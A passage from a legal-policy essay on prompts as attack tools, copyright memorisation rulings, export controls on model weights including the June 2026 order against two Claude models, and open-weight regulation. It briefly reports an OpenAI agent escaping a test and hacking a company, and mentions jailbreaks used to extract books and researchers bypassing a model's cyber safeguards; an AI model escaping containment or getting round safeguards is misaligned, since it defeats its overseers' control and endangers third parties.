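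British law avoids this difficulty because section 3A defines "article" to include "any program or data held in electronic form". David's text file is data, so he is guilty because of what he intends. (The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance says that the Act does not define the word, but subsection (4) does.)

A German court would probably reach the opposite result on section 202c. The section lists programs and access codes, not data in general. Germany's constitution forbids courts to extend a criminal law beyond its wording, and the Constitutional Court relied on that rule when it excluded dual-use tools. Under the same rule, a court would find it hard to treat a prompt of a few paragraphs in plain German as a computer program.

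The results differ again if David sells the buyer a complete program with the prompts inside, or gives him an ordinary open-weight model. In every case David has the same criminal intent:

| What David supplies | Budapest Convention, Article 6 | UK, section 3A | Germany, section 202c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ransomware program containing the prompts | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| The prompts alone | Uncertain | Covered | Probably not covered |
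| An ordinary open-weight model | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

The gap in German law has mattered little so far, because LameHug and the other known examples are programs, even though they contain prompts. If David's buyer attacks the hospital, German courts can punish David for aiding that crime even if section 202c doesn't apply, so the gap matters when the police find the prompts before anyone uses them.

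Even if a court treated a prompt as a program, its purpose could be hard to prove. A request to copy some documents doesn't show that its author intends to steal them. In LameHug, the criminal purpose is clear from the rest of the program, which sends the documents to the attackers.

### Protection for security researchers

Researchers need real malware to test defences, and the German case began with people who feared prosecution for such work. A computer science professor in Berlin gave students tools such as nmap, which gathers information about other computers, and knew that a few students had misused security tools. The manager of a security firm obtained malware from dubious internet forums to test clients' systems. The Constitutional Court found that neither was at risk of prosecution. The professor's tools were merely capable of misuse. Some of the manager's malware probably did have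 a criminal purpose, but he was not preparing a crime because he wanted it for tests his clients had authorised.

German law gives less protection to someone who publishes malware openly. On the prevailing view, which the court assumed to be correct, people prepare a crime if they expect someone to use the program to commit a crime and accept that outcome, even if they do not want it. The treaty requires direct intent, which is a higher threshold, and expressly excludes tools for authorised testing or protecting a computer system.

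Section 3A, in its June 2024 text, has no separate defence for research, but researchers commit no offence under it if they lack the forbidden intent or belief. Possession alone is not an offence. The Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to consider whether a tool has widespread legitimate uses, and whether the supplier sent it to a vetted list of security professionals or posted it openly. These factors would favour a company that publishes a general-purpose model, even though it surely knows that some users will misuse it. However, they only guide how prosecutors apply the law and do not create exemptions.

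If a British university had built the New York prototype, making it would have been lawful, because the team did not intend anyone to use it in an attack. Publishing the research would have been riskier. Raz and colleagues released no usable samples, but their paper includes the prompts. The prompts are data under section 3A, so putting them online could count as supplying an article. The British team would be guilty if they believed that criminals were likely to use the prompts, but prosecutors would have to prove that the team believed this and did not merely suspect it. The team could reduce the risk by sharing the prompts only with vetted researchers.

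## Whether a model legally contains what it can reproduce: the GEMA and Getty Images rulings

Under the laws on attack tools, guilt depends on what a prompt or program is for, or what its supplier intends. In copyright disputes over AI models, the question is instead what the weights contain. If the law treats a protected song that a model can regenerate as being in the weights, everyone who downloads the weights copies the song, even if nobody ever asks the model for it. In November 2025, an English court and a German court gave opposite answers a week apart.

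The dispute depends on *memorisation*. Most texts and pictures in the training data leave only a faint trace in the weights, but some leave enough for the model to reproduce them, often because they appeared many times. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) calls a work memorised if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of it from the model. Memorisation happens during training, before any *extraction*, in which a user deliberately gets the copy out.

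### The song lyrics in Munich

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the case concerned GPT-4 and GPT-4o, two models behind ChatGPT. The models reproduced the lyrics largely word for word in response to simple requests.

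The Munich Regional Court compared these answers with the original lyrics and, according to PwC's *LG München*, ruled out coincidence because the texts were too long and complex. The simplicity of the prompts also mattered, because a request that only names a song contains almost none of its lyrics, so the rest must have come from the model.

The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), treats memorised lyrics as a reproduction because the weights fix them in physical form and a user can make them perceptible indirectly, by prompting. EU law gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form", so the court thought it irrelevant that the model held the lyrics only as probabilities. According to Mondaq, those probabilities were often close to 100% for the words of the songs.

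OpenAI relied on an exception that lets people copy works to analyse large amounts of text and data. The court accepted that the exception covered the preparation of training data, but held that it did not cover the memorised lyrics (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). OpenAI also argued that users were responsible for what they made ChatGPT produce, but the court held the company responsible as the models' developer and provider.

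The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on any infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. Filtering ChatGPT's answers would therefore not satisfy the order if a model on a German server still contained the lyrics.

Wyczik's *Lost in (incidental) memorization* objects that the court stretched the meaning of "reproduction" by applying it to an incidental effect of training. That objection would be stronger if the models had produced only an occasional line. It is hard to argue that a model that outputs most of a song on request learned only general facts about German lyrics.

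### The photographs in London

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in England over the image model Stable Diffusion, but dropped most of its copyright claim by the end of the trial. It dropped its complaint about training because there was no evidence that the training took place in Britain. After Stability blocked the relevant prompts, Getty also dropped its complaint about the pictures the model produced, according to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*.

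Getty's remaining argument relied on rules against importing and distributing infringing copies. An imported article can be an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the weights met this test because making them had involved copying its photographs.

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an "article" could be intangible, so a downloadable model could qualify. But she held that an infringing copy must contain, or have once contained, a copy of the work, and that Stable Diffusion's weights never had. She called the weights "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training (quoted in Wiggin, 2025). Stability's copying of photographs while making the weights was not enough to make them an infringing copy.

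The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. As William Fry points out, Getty never claimed that Stable Diffusion stored its photographs, so the judge did not have to decide the legal effect of storage. In Munich, storage was the main issue, and GEMA had outputs to prove it. If Getty had shown that a simple prompt reproduced one of its photographs almost unchanged, an English judge could have applied the Munich court's test and found that the model contained a copy.

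Such evidence may exist for some pictures. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, cite research that extracted training images from Stable Diffusion. (Mark Lemley, a law professor, has previously represented Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic in copyright cases.)

### Appeals and later cases

Both rulings are under appeal. GEMA's case is before the Higher Regional Court in Munich. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that the Court of Appeal would hear Getty's appeal in November 2026.

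In July 2026 the Munich Regional Court also ruled for GEMA against Suno, a company whose model generates music. The order, LG München I (2026), forbids Suno to reproduce five musical works and the refrain of a sixth without GEMA's consent. The ban also covers copying them in the United States to train a model, which is a separate issue from whether the finished model contains them. Each breach can bring a fine of up to €250,000.

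*Like Company v Google*, the first generative AI case before the EU's Court of Justice, may not settle whether a model legally contains what it can reproduce. A Hungarian publisher complains that Google used its articles both in training the Gemini models and in the Gemini chatbot's answers. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), which advises the judges but does not bind them, concludes that training involves reproducing works. But Szpunar calls the questions about training hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles, and recommends that the Court not answer them.

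No US court has decided whether a model contains copies of the works it has memorised, according to Lemley and Cooper. Judges have rejected the broader claim that a model infringes the copyright in everything it was trained on, and one called it "nonsensical". The US Copyright Office considers anything contained in the weights a copy, because the weights are stored in a lasting form. Even if the courts agree, a company could argue that the copy is *fair use*, the US exception for certain unlicensed uses. In 2025, two trial courts accepted that defence for training.

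### Measuring what a model has memorised

Whether a model contains a work is partly a question of fact. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues developed a way to measure it in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They took a 100-token passage from a book, prompted the model with the first 50 tokens, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They then moved ten characters forward and repeated the process until the end of the book.

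A passage's probability is the product of the probabilities of its 50 tokens, so it is tiny unless every token is almost certain. If each token has a 90% chance, the whole passage has a chance of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%.

They tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers used for training. Most models had not memorised most of the books, but there were striking exceptions. The table gives the share of two novels that was extractable at two levels of probability, for three models trained on Books3:

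| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% |

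Average memorisation rates hide large differences between books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages sampled from Books3, yet it had memorised nearly all of *Harry Potter* and George Orwell's *1984*. A court therefore cannot infer from one book how much of another a model has memorised.

These percentages describe separate fragments, and the tester has to supply the 50 tokens before each one to extract it. Extracting text this way gains little, because it requires already having the book. But Cooper and colleagues also gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of *Harry Potter*, and it produced a nearly perfect copy of the entire novel.

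They also checked that the method did not count lucky guesses as memorization. When they tested Llama models on books published after training ended, the only passages that counted as extracted were copyright notices and popular quotations. Lengthening the prompt to 800 tokens made no difference for one of these novels.

### The chance over repeated tries

If a passage has a probability *p* of appearing each time someone runs the prompt, the chance that it appears at least once in *n* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the study's threshold of 0.1%, a thousand tries give 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and it takes about 2,300 tries to reach 90%. If *p* is 50%, four tries give 94%.

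A long text is much harder to extract by chance than a fragment. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of reproducing each of ten consecutive 50-token passages, given that it has reproduced the earlier ones. Its chance of reproducing all 500 tokens in one run is then 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. A person without the original would also have to work out which of about a thousand outputs was correct.

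Such calculations assume that the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. A user who runs the model at home can instead have it search for the most likely continuation. A passage with a probability of 0.1% may still be far more likely than any other continuation, so the search may find it, or something very close to it, on the first attempt. The number of tries needed to reproduce a passage therefore depends on the user's settings as well as the weights.

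### How easy extraction has to be

Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to find a copy in a model only if the work is easy to extract. By that test, Llama 3.1 70B contains *Harry Potter*. If a work appears only after thousands of tries, they think the model holds the ingredients of the work, not the finished work. Otherwise, they argue, a court would have to say that the model also stores the harmless texts from the other tries and every other text it could produce.

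They acknowledge a weakness in that argument. A memorised passage might come up once in a thousand tries and each of the alternatives once in a hundred million, so the memorised text is not just one possibility among many. Grimmelmann's paper with Cooper takes the simpler position that a model that has memorised a work is a copy of it. The test of easy extraction is more practical, but its result can change without any change to the weights. A model lawful to download in 2025 could become an infringing copy in 2027 if researchers found a better prompt.

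Either test would affect open-weight models most, because everyone who downloads Llama 3.1 70B would also be copying *Harry Potter*. The novel would be hard to remove from the weights, because even developers usually can't tell where their model stores a particular text.

### Memorised works, new outputs and long prompts

The Munich court's reasoning applies to works that a model memorised in training. A court can compare the output with the original, and if a short prompt is enough to reproduce the work, this shows that the content came from the weights rather than the prompt.

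It does not apply to a new output of a forbidden kind, such as an abuse image of an imaginary child or malware nobody has written before. The model can produce such an output, but there was no original for the weights to retain. Lemley and Cooper make a similar point about *No Man's Sky*, a video game that generates planets as the player reaches them. They expect a court to say that a planet nobody has visited is not yet in the game, even though the software can create it.

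Courts have sometimes applied copyright law to files that contain none of the protected material. In *Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998), the Ninth Circuit ruled against a company that sold new levels for the game *Duke Nukem 3D*. The level files held no pictures, but they specified which of the game's own pictures to display and where. That decision could help a copyright owner against someone who sells prompts for extracting a memorised novel, but not against someone who sells prompts for new pictures, because it depended on protected material already stored in the game.

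The reasoning also fails if the prompt supplies most of the content. Someone who pastes a poem into a chatbot and asks for it back has not shown that the model contains the poem. Lemley and Cooper compare this to Microsoft Word, which can produce *Hamlet* only if the user types *Hamlet*. Then the work is in the prompt, so whoever saves or sends the prompt has the copy.

The length of the prompt is only a rough guide, because a long prompt may add no content. Researchers extracted large parts of books from several commercial chatbots, but for some of the chatbots they first needed a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get around the model's refusals. Fine-tuning can also release a work that was already in the base model. After another team trained models on some books, the models reproduced other books they had memorised earlier.

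### From copyright to criminal possession

A prosecutor might argue that if weights can contain a song, they can also contain an illegal picture, so anyone who has the weights possesses the picture. The wording of some laws gives this argument some support. In English law, an indecent photograph of a child includes electronic data "capable of conversion into a photograph", and the US federal definition is similar. Those words plainly cover an ordinary image file. But an image model's weights can be used to generate almost any picture, so a literal reading would make everyone with a copy of SDXL guilty of possessing pictures that nobody has ever generated.

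Even if a court limited the argument to pictures the model had memorised, accepting it would extend the law a long way. Copying a work can infringe copyright even if the person did not know it was protected, and a court can respond with an order or damages. A conviction for possession, however, can mean prison, and generally requires that people know they have the thing and can control it. In *R v Porter* (2006), the English Court of Appeal held that people do not possess deleted pictures on their own computers if they cannot retrieve them. A memorised picture that no known prompt reproduces is in much the same position.

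People who download a model also cannot practically find out what it has memorised. The study by Cooper and colleagues took 394 days of GPU time and covered about 0.1% of the books in one collection. An equivalent test for abuse images would require the owner to have the illegal originals for comparison. Britain's offence of having an image-generator avoids this problem because it depends on what someone made or adapted the model to do.

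The argument is much stronger for an adapter deliberately trained on a single illegal photograph until a trigger word reliably reproduces it. The sender knows what is in the file, the prompt supplies none of the photograph's content, and the output can be compared with the original. Such an adapter would work much like a compressed picture, and a court could treat it as one without deciding what general-purpose models contain.

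## Export controls on model weights and the June 2026 order on two Claude models

Export law restricts where model weights go and who may use them, whereas copyright disputes over AI models depend on what the weights contain. The US government has twice tried to restrict models through export law. In January 2025 it published a rule on the weights of the largest closed models, but four months later it announced that it would not enforce the rule. In June 2026 it sent a letter to Anthropic, a US AI company, which responded by switching off two Claude models worldwide. Neither measure applied to weights that anyone could already download.

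### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule a week before it left office. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the rule mainly to control where advanced AI chips went, but also added a category for model weights. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's analysis, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the category covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The bureau used the amount of computing as a rough measure of a model's ability. The threshold was about double the largest training runs of the time, so no existing model reached it.

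A company needed a licence to send such weights abroad. Officials would normally refuse one unless the recipient had its headquarters in the United States or one of 18 allied countries. Companies from those countries could generally receive weights without a licence if they stored them securely. The rule also covered weights that a foreign developer produced on chips subject to US export rules.

Open-weight models were exempt. The bureau said the economic and social benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for the time being, partly because the best open models were less capable than the best closed ones. The exemption matched the general exclusion for published technology and had the same odd effect. Carla could post her receiver drawing online but needed a licence to email it to Germany, and a developer could publish weights without a licence but needed one to send them to a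 single laboratory in Brazil. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises the rule for leaving most open-source AI development outside the controls.

Stronger open models also weakened the control on closed ones. The rule did not cover a closed model if its training took less computing than a developer would need to match the best open model. This was sensible because there is little point in guarding weights when anyone can download something equally good. But it meant that the release of a single powerful open model, perhaps by a Chinese company, could remove a whole class of closed weights from control.

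The rule also covered fine-tunes. If a company trained an open-weight model further and kept the result private, the new weights were controlled only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of all the operations used to train the model, including the extra training, whichever was higher. For a base model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the extra training would have to exceed about 6.7 × 10²⁵. The yarn-art adapter, which took 31 minutes to train on one graphics card, needed perhaps 10¹⁸ operations at most, tens of millions of times too few. A compute threshold can identify the most capable models, but it won't catch an adapter like this one made for a harmful purpose.

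Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found on 12 May 2026 that Commerce had not taken the steps needed to repeal the rule. It was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, though many later accounts describe it as rescinded. The GAO also found that the instruction not to enforce was itself a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress. The GAO cannot make Commerce enforce anything, but an exporter who ignored the rule was relying only on the administration's announcement, and the government has five years to bring a case.

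### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations could use it, for defending software against attack. Anthropic ran both models on servers it controlled and did not publish their weights.

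Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes its main sentence, which required Anthropic until further notice to obtain an "individually-validated license" before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". A foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order covered a customer in Toronto, a student on a visa in Boston and some of Anthropic's engineers.

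Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Both models were off by midnight, according to R Street's *The Fable Fiasco*.

The order followed a report from Amazon researchers who found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, says Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the government had first asked Anthropic, without success, to pause the release. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that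 the weakness was narrow, that the letter gave no details of the government's concern, and that the same standard would stop nearly every new model from any company.

Anthropic later reported that weaker models could do everything in the Amazon report. If that is right, the order kept little from a foreign spy agency, but Anthropic had the most to gain from this finding. The government offered no public evidence against it. Some people suspected that the order had a different motive, because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after the company refused to let it use Claude for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

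The restrictions ended in two stages. On 26 June a second letter allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and that Fable 5 remained under the original order. On 30 June Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, work with the government on release standards and report malicious activity. It had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but refused harmless programming requests more often. Fable 5 was available again on 1 July.

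### "Is informed" letters

The Commerce Department normally restricts an export by adding the item to a published list. It can instead send one company a private "is informed" letter, which requires that company to get a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation usually requires.

The department had fairly often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but a letter covering every foreigner in the world was new. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that such letters usually concern particular customers and that public restrictions often follow.

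Few officials need to agree before a letter goes out. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review ordinary licence applications, but Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that those departments had not reviewed this letter and did not have to. S&P Global (2026) reports that members of both parties questioned the bureau's approach, and one complained that private letters were replacing rules that apply equally to everyone. Judge Fletcher objected in *Bernstein* that officials had almost unlimited discretion over encryption licences and no firm deadline, and the same objections would apply to this letter.

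Lutnick cited two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military intelligence service in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials some basis for seeing such a risk. But that power is about specific countries, so a licence requirement for China would not normally stop a sale to Canada, and the firm knew of no precedent for using it against every foreign person.

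Four House members, two from each party, asked in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice that the 2018 Act requires before officials identify a technology as emerging. They also asked whether open-weight models still in public use had the same capability.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

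Lutnick's letter required a licence to export "the Mythos or Fable models". A customer who prompts Fable 5 receives an answer, not the model, so the letter restricted customers only if answering their prompts counts as an export.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) identifies three things the government might treat as the export: the weights, the outputs, or access to the running model. The weights fit the regulations most easily because they are technology that someone can copy and carry away. Under the *deemed export* rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country. But Fable 5's weights stayed on the servers, so a control on weights alone would have affected Anthropic's foreign engineers and hardly any customers.

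A model's output could also be an export. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and a detailed enough answer about a cyberweapon might qualify. This theory resembles the older controls on blueprints. It would justify restricting particular answers, but it doesn't easily justify cutting off someone who wants help with a spreadsheet. The letter also named no controlled item that the models' answers would help to build.

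The remaining issue is access, which the order stopped in practice. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the bureau told companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if they received no technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions ever since. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access. The bill suggests that the bureau did not already have that power.

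The government's best argument is *distillation*, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of prompts and trains its own model on the answers. This transfers some of the original's ability without moving any weights. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can laboriously work back from object code to something like the source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. It would be odd if a chatbot's answers counted as a release of the model, since they reveal less about the model than object code reveals about a program.

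The same essay suggests that Anthropic could have invoked the exclusion for published software. That argument seems weaker, because customers who can only send prompts have no copy of the software to pass on.

The critics are probably right that answering a prompt is not an export under the existing text. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, thought the letter so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. But the letter included a threat of "prompt criminal and civil penalties", and Anthropic chose to negotiate. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, which has staff in Canada, did sue on 23 June, The Next Web (2026) reported. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

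An order with a doubtful legal basis can still influence other companies. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The executive order expressly created no licensing requirement. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". OpenAI received no such letter, but it limited the first release of its next model to a small group of partners at the government's request.

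### What an order can do once people have the weights

Lutnick's letter worked within hours because Anthropic controlled every running copy of the two models, including those it offered through other companies' cloud services. One company could therefore cut off access for hundreds of millions of people and restore it just as easily.

If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the letter would have arrived three days too late. The company could have closed its website and deleted its upload, and Commerce could have pressed sites such as Hugging Face to delete it too, but neither step would have affected copies people had already downloaded. Some of those people would have been abroad, beyond the practical reach of US law. Anyone passing on a copy could also have relied on the exclusion for published technology.

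An open-weight model is as difficult to repair as it is to recall. Every user of Fable 5 got the new filter when the service came back, whether they wanted it or not. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but people who prefer the old one can keep it. The European think tank CFG writes in *Towards European open digital ecosystems* that users can remove an open-weight model's guardrails "with minimal effort".

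The models Anthropic tested against the Amazon report included Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. Anthropic says Kimi K2.7 could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found. The government closed a service that kept records of its users and could block them, while people could keep using a Chinese model that was comparable at this task. The order could do little about any capability that had already reached open weights. It could still have served a purpose if Mythos 5 had other abilities that no open model matched, as Anthropic says it did.

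Someone who downloads a model's weights may still lack the hardware to run them. Govrin, in *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules*, reports that Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion weights. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of nearly 60 24 GB consumer graphics cards. Most people who want to use such a model will rent computing power, and a government may be able to regulate the supplier. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accordingly argues that controls can still work after publication, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

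Chips are the obvious thing to control because they are physical goods. Restricting them may keep the largest models out of the hands of small groups for a while. It doesn't affect the image models and adapters that already run on a single home computer, and developers keep finding ways to make smaller models do what only large ones could do before.

### China's draft controls

Observers have expected Beijing to restrict open-weight models since the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong one in January 2025. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the government has not decided whether to do so. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, but also for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster reads this as a long-standing habit of insisting on both development and security even when they conflict.

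On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including ones that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would apply to deploying a restricted model overseas, but not to letting foreigners use it through a website, app or programming interface. Technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

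The Chinese draft is clearer than Lutnick's letter about what counts as an export:

| Measure | Sending private weights abroad | Answering a foreigner's prompt | Publishing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Diffusion Rule (not enforced) | Licence for the largest models | Not covered | No licence |
| US order of June 2026 (withdrawn) | Licence for two models | Licence, if access is an export | Not addressed |
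| Chinese draft of October 2026 | Licence for listed technologies | Not covered | Simplified licensing, with already public technology exempt |

The provision for simplified licensing suggests that a company might need permission before first publishing a restricted model, though nobody would need permission to share it afterwards. If the final version works that way, Chinese officials could stop a release before it became irreversible. How often they did so would depend on which models they listed, and the ministry says most AI technology will stay freely exportable.

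### The EU AI Act

The European Union regulates open-weight models as products on its own market, not as exports. Under the AI Act of 2024, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on their models. Developers are exempt from both duties if they publish the weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information about the model's architecture and use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

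The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the US threshold. Developers of these models, including open ones, must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. The Act does not forbid anyone to publish them.

The European Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine one that refuses. For a hosted model, such a request could take effect as quickly as Lutnick's letter did. If others have already downloaded the weights, the developer could comply by taking down its own copy and asking them to delete theirs, so the duties that matter most for an open model are those that apply before release.

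### The dispute over publishing weights

Masnick's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) reports that the Trump administration considered banning or limiting open-weight models in July 2026 because it was concerned about Chinese ones. Much of the AI industry objected in an open letter organised by the chip company Nvidia. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late. Anthropic did not sign, but it also opposed a blanket ban, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Masnick argues that the restrictions Anthropic would accept would remove most of what makes open models useful.

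In August, however, the administration completed the guidelines for its voluntary pre-release reviews, which apply only to closed American models with leading cyber capabilities. Ramkumar (2026), in the Wall Street Journal report *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, says that open models from US companies are exempt. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, adds that the White House had no plans to publish the guidelines. The reviews therefore exclude American open models, which nobody can switch off after release, even though they cover closed models that their developers could later switch off.

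Two members of Congress proposed a different approach, the AI Kill Switch Act, in July after an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and hacked a company. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) describes the bill. Such a switch depends on someone controlling the computers that run the model, so it would face the same limit as the June order.

Supporters argue that open weights increase competition and lower prices. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the industry letter, also says that customers can adapt open models and avoid dependence on one supplier. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that if US rules penalise open models, other countries will take the lead in them. This concern is reasonable because a US ban would not stop Moonshot or DeepSeek from publishing, and American companies might build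 on Chinese models instead.

Researchers benefit from open models because they can examine them directly. The memorisation study by Cooper and colleagues, for example, required the probability of every token, which a chatbot company does not have to reveal. Security teams benefit because no one can cut off their access to a model they run themselves. When Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, technology executives complained in a letter to Lutnick that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. The shutdown would not have affected a hospital running its own open-weight model.

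That independence is also the main argument against release, since it benefits attackers as well as hospitals. Even Nvidia concedes in its letter that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that developers can't control them once they are released. Licensing every download would restore some control, but according to an article in Just Security, developers would then have to check who each user was, which would effectively end open access. Licensing would also do little about misuse by people inside the country.

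If the June order was a mistake, customers lost two models for less than three weeks, whereas nobody can undo the publication of weights that turn out to be dangerous. The Fifth Circuit reasoned the same way about Defense Distributed's gun files. In both cases, the strength of the argument depends on how serious the permanent harm is. For a new model, the relevant harm is what it makes possible beyond what existing open models already allow.

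*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes deciding model by model how openly to release weights, with more openness for models that developers have shown to be safe. A developer could, for example, offer a model as a hosted service for six months, watch how people misuse it and publish the weights only if the results were reassuring. The delay would disadvantage researchers and competitors, and the trial would miss some misuse that appears only after people remove the safeguards. But the developer could still decide against publishing after the six months, which would be impossible if it had already released the weights.

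## Whether free-speech law protects prompts, fine-tunes and weights

A US law that banned an adapter, or required a licence to publish weights, would almost certainly face a First Amendment challenge. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. Appeals courts have ruled on encryption code, DVD software and gun files, but none of those cases involved model weights. Lawyers therefore argue from those cases, and they disagree about whether a file of weights is more like a book or a machine part.

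### Weights as instructions to a machine

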